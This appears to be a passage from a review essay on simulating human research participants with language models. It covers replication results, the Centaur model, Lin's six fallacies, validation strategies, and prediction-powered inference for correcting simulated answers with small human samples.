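|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra points for headlines from one's own side over the other side | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Effect of the label | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Difference in that effect between political groups | 0.002 | Negligible | 0.008 | 0.011 |
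| Correlation with how people's ratings changed, by headline and group | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

All three models match the direction and significance of the label's effect in humans, but Llama's effect is 56 times as large. Llama may simply have copied the verdict it had just read. Its responses also did not depend on whether a headline suited the persona's politics. Gemma reproduced the human ordering for politics but with a smaller gap, and it exaggerated how differently the political groups responded to the label.

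GPT-5.2's results were close to people's on almost every measure, including effect size. This is one of the best matches in the literature, though it comes from one experiment and one prompt. It also shows that models don't always greatly exaggerate effects. Temperature 0 removes random variation between runs, which should inflate an effect measured as a share of variation, yet GPT-5.2's effect stayed small, probably because the personas and headlines supplied enough variation.

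### Training a model on human answers

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and dozens of colleagues trained an existing language model further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text with each participant's choices. They wanted the resulting model, Centaur, to cover behaviour in many kinds of task, because existing theories are narrower. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn, plan or explore.

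Training Centaur on 160 experiments is useful for simulation only if it improves predictions beyond the training data. The easiest test is to predict the behaviour of new people in an experiment used for training. A familiar task with a new cover story or a changed structure is harder, and an entirely new experiment is hardest. Centaur made better predictions than the original language model in all of these cases, and it outperformed specialised cognitive models on new people in familiar experiments.

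Centaur's advantage on unseen experiments in the later Psych-201 comparison is some evidence that it can generalise to new experiments, which is the hardest case. But the advantage was small by the usual convention. Many psychology experiments are also variations on a few standard tasks, so an experiment can be new to Centaur and still be similar to the 160 it was trained on.

Centaur's score also measures something easier than simulation. Centaur predicts each choice from everything the real person has done so far. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that had learned only this habit would score 0.50 per choice on the measure described earlier (lower is better), compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. If that model played the game alone, it would keep repeating its own choices whether or not they were rewarded. A simulated participant has to produce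 its own history, so good predictions of the next choice do not guarantee a realistic session.

### Which experiments models reproduce

Models do best when one participant reads a text in which one detail changes. In the operations experiments, the 11 models reproduced 67% of the cases with a single decision-maker and 39% of those with several. Cui and colleagues' lower replication rate for interactions than for main effects fits this pattern, although interactions are also harder to replicate with people. Models also did better on studies that could go into a prompt unchanged. Cui and colleagues had to adapt about a third of their prompts, for example by describing a picture in words. GPT-4 reproduced 69% of main effects with adapted prompts and 80% with the others. The studies that needed adapting may have been more complicated to begin with, which may explain some of the gap.

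Cui and colleagues found lower replication rates for studies about ethics and race, and suspect that post-training makes models cautious and politically correct. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in field experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. But models can reproduce some results on sensitive topics. Two models reproduced the side-effect study, which is about moral blame, almost perfectly, and GPT-5.2 reproduced partisan judgements of headlines when the persona included a political party.

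A study's fame does not seem to help models much in replicating its results. The 12 classics in HumanStudy-Bench are surely in the models' training data, yet the models did worse on them than GPT-4 did on scenario experiments drawn at random from journals. The two scores are not directly comparable, but if models succeeded mainly through recall, they should have done well on the classics. A more likely explanation is that a sensible reader could guess the results of many scenario experiments, but not the surprising results of many classics.

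The forecasting studies partly support the explanation that models make informed guesses, as human forecasters do. GPT-4 did about as well as human forecasters, which fits this explanation. However, Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, so the two must make partly different mistakes. Researchers could test the explanation directly by checking whether models also succeed on the findings that human forecasters predicted poorly.

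## What simulated results can show about people

Once a model has reproduced the known results in some area, a researcher will want to ask it something nobody has yet tested on people. Researchers disagree about how much the answer shows about people. Horton, Filippas and Manning treat a simulation as a kind of theory, useful for deciding what to test. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues) accept simulated answers as data, but only alongside answers from real participants. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) rejects the idea that models can replace participants.

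These researchers all want human data before anyone draws a firm conclusion about people, and Lin also sees models as useful for exploring hypotheses. They disagree about how much a simulation contributes before then, and whether it can reduce the number of people a study needs.

### Simulation as theory

Horton and his co-authors think that running an experiment on a language model is more like building a toy model in economics than doing empirical work, even though the researcher designs an experiment, collects answers and analyses them. Their example is the puzzle of why large firms pay more than small ones for apparently similar workers. An economist would start with a perfectly competitive market, find that it predicts no gap, and add one realistic feature at a time, working out the consequences by hand. With a language model, she can simulate a job seeker who has offers from a startup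 and a large company. The job seeker might accept a lower starting wage at the large company, expecting faster raises and a smaller risk of layoffs. This would let large firms offer lower starting pay, so it does not explain why theirs is higher, but it gives the economist a reason to collect data on how wages grow at firms of different sizes.

The main advantage of a language model over a formula is flexibility. Charness and Rabin's utility function predicts how one player divides money with another. It does not account for a third player, and if half of the players were friends, an economist would have to add a term and estimate the function again. A prompt can include the friendships or the third player in one sentence.

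An economist can trace a formula's bad prediction to a parameter or an assumption, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a language model. Horton and his co-authors recommend writing the theory into the prompt as an explicit rule, such as caring only about the total payoff, and checking in simple games that the model follows it. This helps, but in simple games the rule gives the prediction without the model. The model contributes most where the rule is ambiguous, as when a selfish player has to guess what the other will do, and in those cases the calibrated personas' choices were still far from those of humans.

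In the strategy Hullman and colleagues call "simulate-then-validate", a researcher simulates many possible studies and runs only the promising ones on people. How many studies this avoids depends on how rare good designs are. Suppose 10 of 100 designs would work on people. At the rates Cui and colleagues found for GPT-4, and assuming half of its false positives point in the predicted direction, the simulation would select about 8 of the 10 good designs and 32 of the 90 bad ones. The researcher would run about 40 studies instead of 100, and a fifth of them would succeed instead of a tenth. That is a useful reduction, but the researcher would miss about two good designs without knowing it.

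Screening probably works worst for small effects, which are common in social science. In the scenarios that Manning, Zhu and Horton simulated for *Automated Social Science*, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and Hullman and colleagues point out that the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

Piloting is less risky when the aim is only to improve the design. Researchers can use simulated answers to test a questionnaire's branching, try out the analysis code, or see what happens when the data violate an assumption. Simulated participants are probably less useful for finding out whether a task is confusing. Most of Oprea's participants made mistakes on the comprehension questions about lotteries and mirrors, while the more capable models often worked out the expected value.

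### The comparison with human forecasters

Horton and his co-authors also argue that a simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. They cite several studies in which trained social scientists forecast the results of experiments poorly, so a model may only need to improve on human judgement.

This is a good argument about choosing designs, where the alternative is usually a researcher's hunch. Pooled expert forecasts are a tougher comparison, and those that Lippert, Dreber and colleagues collected from 119 experts did about as well as GPT-4. But few laboratories can consult 119 experts before each study, so a model that matches them would be valuable.

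The argument doesn't apply to estimating an effect. Someone who needs to know how much a message changes behaviour can run an experiment, so a simulation should be compared with that experiment. A simulation that predicts better than a poor forecaster may still be too inaccurate to replace the measurement.

If thousands of laboratories screened their ideas with the same few models, they would all tend to drop the same good ideas, whereas individual forecasters make different mistakes. Hullman and colleagues mention a related worry, raised by Messeri and Crockett, that scientists may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those they can test with the tool.

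### Lin's six fallacies

Some people have proposed going much further than piloting. Lin quotes a company that sells user research "without the users". He identifies six mistakes behind the idea of replacement:

- **Equating word prediction with human intelligence.** Models learn from text, without a body, emotions or a social life, so fluent answers do not show that they think as people do.
- **Treating a model as the average human.** Developers try to build models that outperform people, and the training text over-represents rich Western countries and recent years.
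- **Taking agreement as explanation.** A digital clock and a mechanical clock show the same time but work differently.
- **Treating the model as a person.** For example, some researchers have argued that a model can only count as one participant, as if it had a single mind. Lin, like Horton, replies that one model can play many roles.
- **Treating identities as fixed.** A prompt that says only "Black woman" assumes that the label determines how someone behaves. Lin prefers a description with more context, such as a young entrepreneur from Atlanta who cares about sustainable fashion.
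- **Substituting model data for human evidence.** Nobody can assume in advance that a model answers like a particular group. Researchers have to check against people, which removes much of the reason for replacing them.

The published version, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, distinguishes functional equivalence, where a model gives the same outputs as people, from mechanistic equivalence, where it produces them in the same way. A researcher who just wants to know how many people would accept $2 in the ultimatum game needs only functional equivalence. Lin also argues in the preprint that no efficient algorithm could reproduce human behaviour in all circumstances. Even if that is true, simulating one game doesn't require such an algorithm.

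How a model produces its results still matters when a researcher applies it to a new case. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) describes the dispute over this in philosophy of science. Reliabilists hold that an opaque model is acceptable if it has a good record. Their opponents also want to know how it reaches its results, because a flawed procedure can produce correct ones. A record is most convincing when the new task resembles the old ones. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether it was right, while a model that simulates a new experiment has a record only on other experiments. Lin notes that people's attitudes also shift after the training text ends, so a match with an old survey does not guarantee a match with current attitudes.

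The last fallacy is the most serious problem for anyone hoping to save money with simulations. If every simulation needs a human study to confirm it, the researcher might as well run only the human study. Whether simulation can still save money depends on how many people the check requires and how the researcher uses their answers.

### Two ways to validate a simulation

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two strategies. In the first, heuristic validation, the researcher shows that a model agrees with people in one setting and then uses the model alone in a related one. The evidence of agreement might be that the effects point the same way, that the answers have similar distributions, or that readers can't tell which answers came from people. Xie and colleagues, for example, found that GPT models behaved like people in trust games and argued that researchers could use them to study human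 trust more broadly. Others have proposed simulating groups that are hard to recruit, or people from the past.

In statistical calibration, the researcher collects some human answers in the study itself, measures the model's errors against them, and uses those errors to correct the final estimate.

Ludwig and colleagues worked out what has to be true before a researcher can use a model's answers without correction. One condition is that there is no training leakage, meaning that contamination must not make the model look better on the tested cases than on the cases of interest. The other concerns the errors. Many statistics are the solution θ of an equation of the form

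average of g(V, W; θ) = 0

where V is the human answer and W is everything else in the analysis, such as the condition. For a mean, g is simply V − θ. Replacing V with the model's answer must leave the average of g unchanged. For a mean, this requires the model's errors to average zero. For the difference between two conditions, the average error must be the same in both.

A model whose answers are accurate can still give a wrong estimate of an experiment's effect. If its answers on a 100-point scale are 2 points too high in the treatment group and 2 points too low in the control group, a real effect of 4 points will appear as 8. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the resulting estimate was biased by about 30% and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

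Ludwig and colleagues prove that only a model with no errors is safe for every possible study. A study that compares two conditions only needs the errors to be equal in both, but checking this requires human answers from both conditions.

Researchers can partly avoid the leakage problem by listing all the scenarios they care about, such as every combination of group size and starting money in a game, and collecting human answers for a random sample. They use one part of the sample to choose a prompt and the rest to measure its accuracy, as Manning and Horton (2025) did. This gives a fair estimate of the average accuracy over the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. The estimate does not cover scenarios outside the list or show that errors cancel between conditions.

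### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Heuristic validation often relies on how realistic the simulated answers look. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether more realistic answers also give more accurate estimates of treatment effects. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku answered as each of these people, based on a profile that included age, country and political views.

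The table compares the models with two ordinary regressions. All figures are average errors in points on a 100-point scale.

| | Three language models | Two regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Error in individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Error in the effect of a message | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The models' answers were almost as realistic as those of the regressions, but their errors on the effects were twice as large. The comparison favoured the regressions, which had learned from human answers. Still, a researcher who checked only how realistic the models' answers were would not have noticed the larger errors on the effects, since the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10 across countries, models and prompts.

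A model can miss the effect of a message with little loss of accuracy on individual answers. If people's answers differ by 25 points from one person to the next and a message moves everyone by 3, a model that ignored the message would be at most 3 points worse on each answer. That is hardly noticeable, but the model would miss the entire effect.

Li and Ji also imitated a researcher who chooses a prompt before the treatment results exist, by comparing prompts on people who had seen no message. The most realistic prompt gave the model the real answers of six similar people. Compared with the basic prompt, it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude, the error in the effect on behaviour rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the model infer the person's values and sense of obligation before answering, reduced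 the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a researcher judging by realism could easily have rejected it.

Two further experiments on climate communication, with 20,785 participants, also showed no consistent relationship. All three models are small and inexpensive. Stronger models may well estimate the effects better, but realism would still not be a good test of whether their estimates are better.

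### Correcting the model with a small human sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to use a model's predictions without assuming that they are accurate. In the basic version, the researcher averages the model's predictions over many cases, then uses a small human sample to correct that average by adding the mean difference between each human response and the model's prediction of it.

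Here is an invented example. A researcher asks 200 people to rate the fairness of a price rise from 1 to 10, and the average is 5.0. The model reads a description of each of the same 200 people and predicts an average of 5.6. It then predicts an average of 5.5 for 10,000 other descriptions from the same population. The estimate is

5.5 + (5.0 − 5.6) = 4.9

Comparing the model's predictions for the 200 participants with its predictions for the wider population cancels out its general tendency to rate too high and leaves a small adjustment. The predictions were 0.1 higher for the participants, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many lenient people.

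The plain version trusts the model fully for this adjustment, which can do more harm than good. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ:

estimate = human average − λ × (average prediction for the same people − average prediction for the others)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain version, and λ = 0 uses only the human answers. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 5.0 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.95. If a researcher chooses λ to minimise the variance, the estimate should, in large samples, be at least as good as one from the human answers alone. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains that the best weight is closely related to the correlation between the human answers and the predictions.

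Let σ be the standard deviation of both the human and the model answers, ρ the correlation between them, and n the number of people. If simulated answers are unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

σ² × (1 + λ² − 2λρ) / n

With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the variance is σ²/n, the same as from the human answers alone. Subtracting the predictions removes the variation they share with the human answers but adds just as much variation of their own. The best weight is λ = ρ = 0.5, which gives a variance of 0.75 × σ²/n, so 200 people with predictions give the same precision as 200 / 0.75, or about 267, people without them.

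The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The last column shows the proportion of people a researcher can leave out without losing precision, which is ρ² when the weight is optimal.

| Correlation between human and model answers | 200 people are worth, plain version | 200 people are worth, best weight | People saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 208 | 4% |
| 0.35 | 154 | 228 | 12% |
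| 0.5 | 200 | 267 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 | 81% |

With a correlation of 0.5, 2,000 simulated answers make 200 people as informative as about 259. An unlimited number of answers would raise that only to about 267, so the gain depends mostly on the quality of the predictions. At $3 per participant, the 67 extra people would have cost about $200, which may be less than the cost of the time a researcher spends writing and testing prompts. In a large health study where each participant costs hundreds of dollars, needing a quarter fewer participants would save a lot of money.

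Gains in practice have been smaller. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) call a study that combines human and simulated answers a mixed-subjects design, and use the method to decide how many of each to buy with a given budget. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% on two large surveys. By the formula for a simple average, both gains correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between human and simulated answers.

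The relevant correlation is between individual people's answers and the model's predictions for them. It averaged only 0.20 for the digital twins that Peng and colleagues built. The correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found doesn't help here because it is between the average effects of different experiments. If a model gives everyone in a condition the same answer, the two averages in the brackets are equal and the model contributes nothing, even if that answer is the correct average.

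A correlation across experiments is useful when each experimental design counts as one case, as in Ludwig and colleagues' discussion of simulation. For example, a researcher who wants the average effect of a huge collection of possible messages might test a random 100 on people and simulate the rest. At a correlation of 0.85, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 360 human experiments. But it would not show which message is best, and the correlations were lower in the megastudies.

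The correction makes prompt hacking much less rewarding, because the corrected results from every prompt estimate the human value, and searching across prompts can exploit only chance variation.

Correcting simulated results with human answers also changes what makes a prompt good. A model used alone has to get the effect right. With the correction, the human answers correct the estimated effect, and the model helps by predicting which people in each condition will give higher or lower answers. A prompt that makes individual answers more realistic could therefore be a bad choice when the model is used alone but a good one when its results are corrected.

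The method requires the simulated people to come from the same population as the real ones, or to be reweighted to match it. The model must not have learned from the human answers used for the correction. The human sample must also be large enough to measure the model's errors reliably, and Hullman and colleagues point out that a sample that large may answer the question without the model. Labelling text is easier than predicting people's answers. Ludwig and colleagues used models to sort 5,000 descriptions of Congressional bills by topic, with human labels for 250 of them. The corrected estimates were always more accurate on average than those from the 250 labels alone. The topic of a bill is fairly stable, whereas people may answer the same question differently a few weeks later, which limits how well any model can predict their answers.

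This partly answers Lin's last objection. A simulation can still be useful when it has to be checked against people, because researchers can use the same human answers both to check it and as data. For now, most of the information still has to come from people.

### What people say and what they do

Economists generally trust what people do more than what they say they would do, which is a reason to doubt results from language models, since they learn from text. Horton and his co-authors reply that text contains more than claims made to impress others. People also write about how they plan to negotiate and what they really intend, and the internet contains records of purchases and ratings.

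This shows that the training data contain information about behaviour, but not that models use it well. Li and Ji's experiment measured action with a task that let participants have up to eight trees planted. Among the human participants, belief in climate change correlated with action at only 0.11. In GPT-4o mini's simulated answers, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. The simulated answers seem to reflect an assumption that people who care about the climate act accordingly.

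Li and Ji then rewrote three of the interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive content. GPT-4o mini's estimates for beliefs and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but its estimates for action showed no consistent pattern. Telling the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes reduced the error for one intervention, hardly changed it for another, and increased it by 8 points for the third. The weak link between attitudes and behaviour is well known and certainly appears in the training text, but that evidently isn't enough for the model to predict how a particular message will change what people do.

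Prediction-powered inference can't by itself show how people would really behave, because it corrects the model towards whatever the researcher measured in people. If 200 participants say how much they would give to charity, the corrected estimate is of what people say they would give. To estimate real donations, the researcher has to give the 200 participants real money and the chance to donate it.
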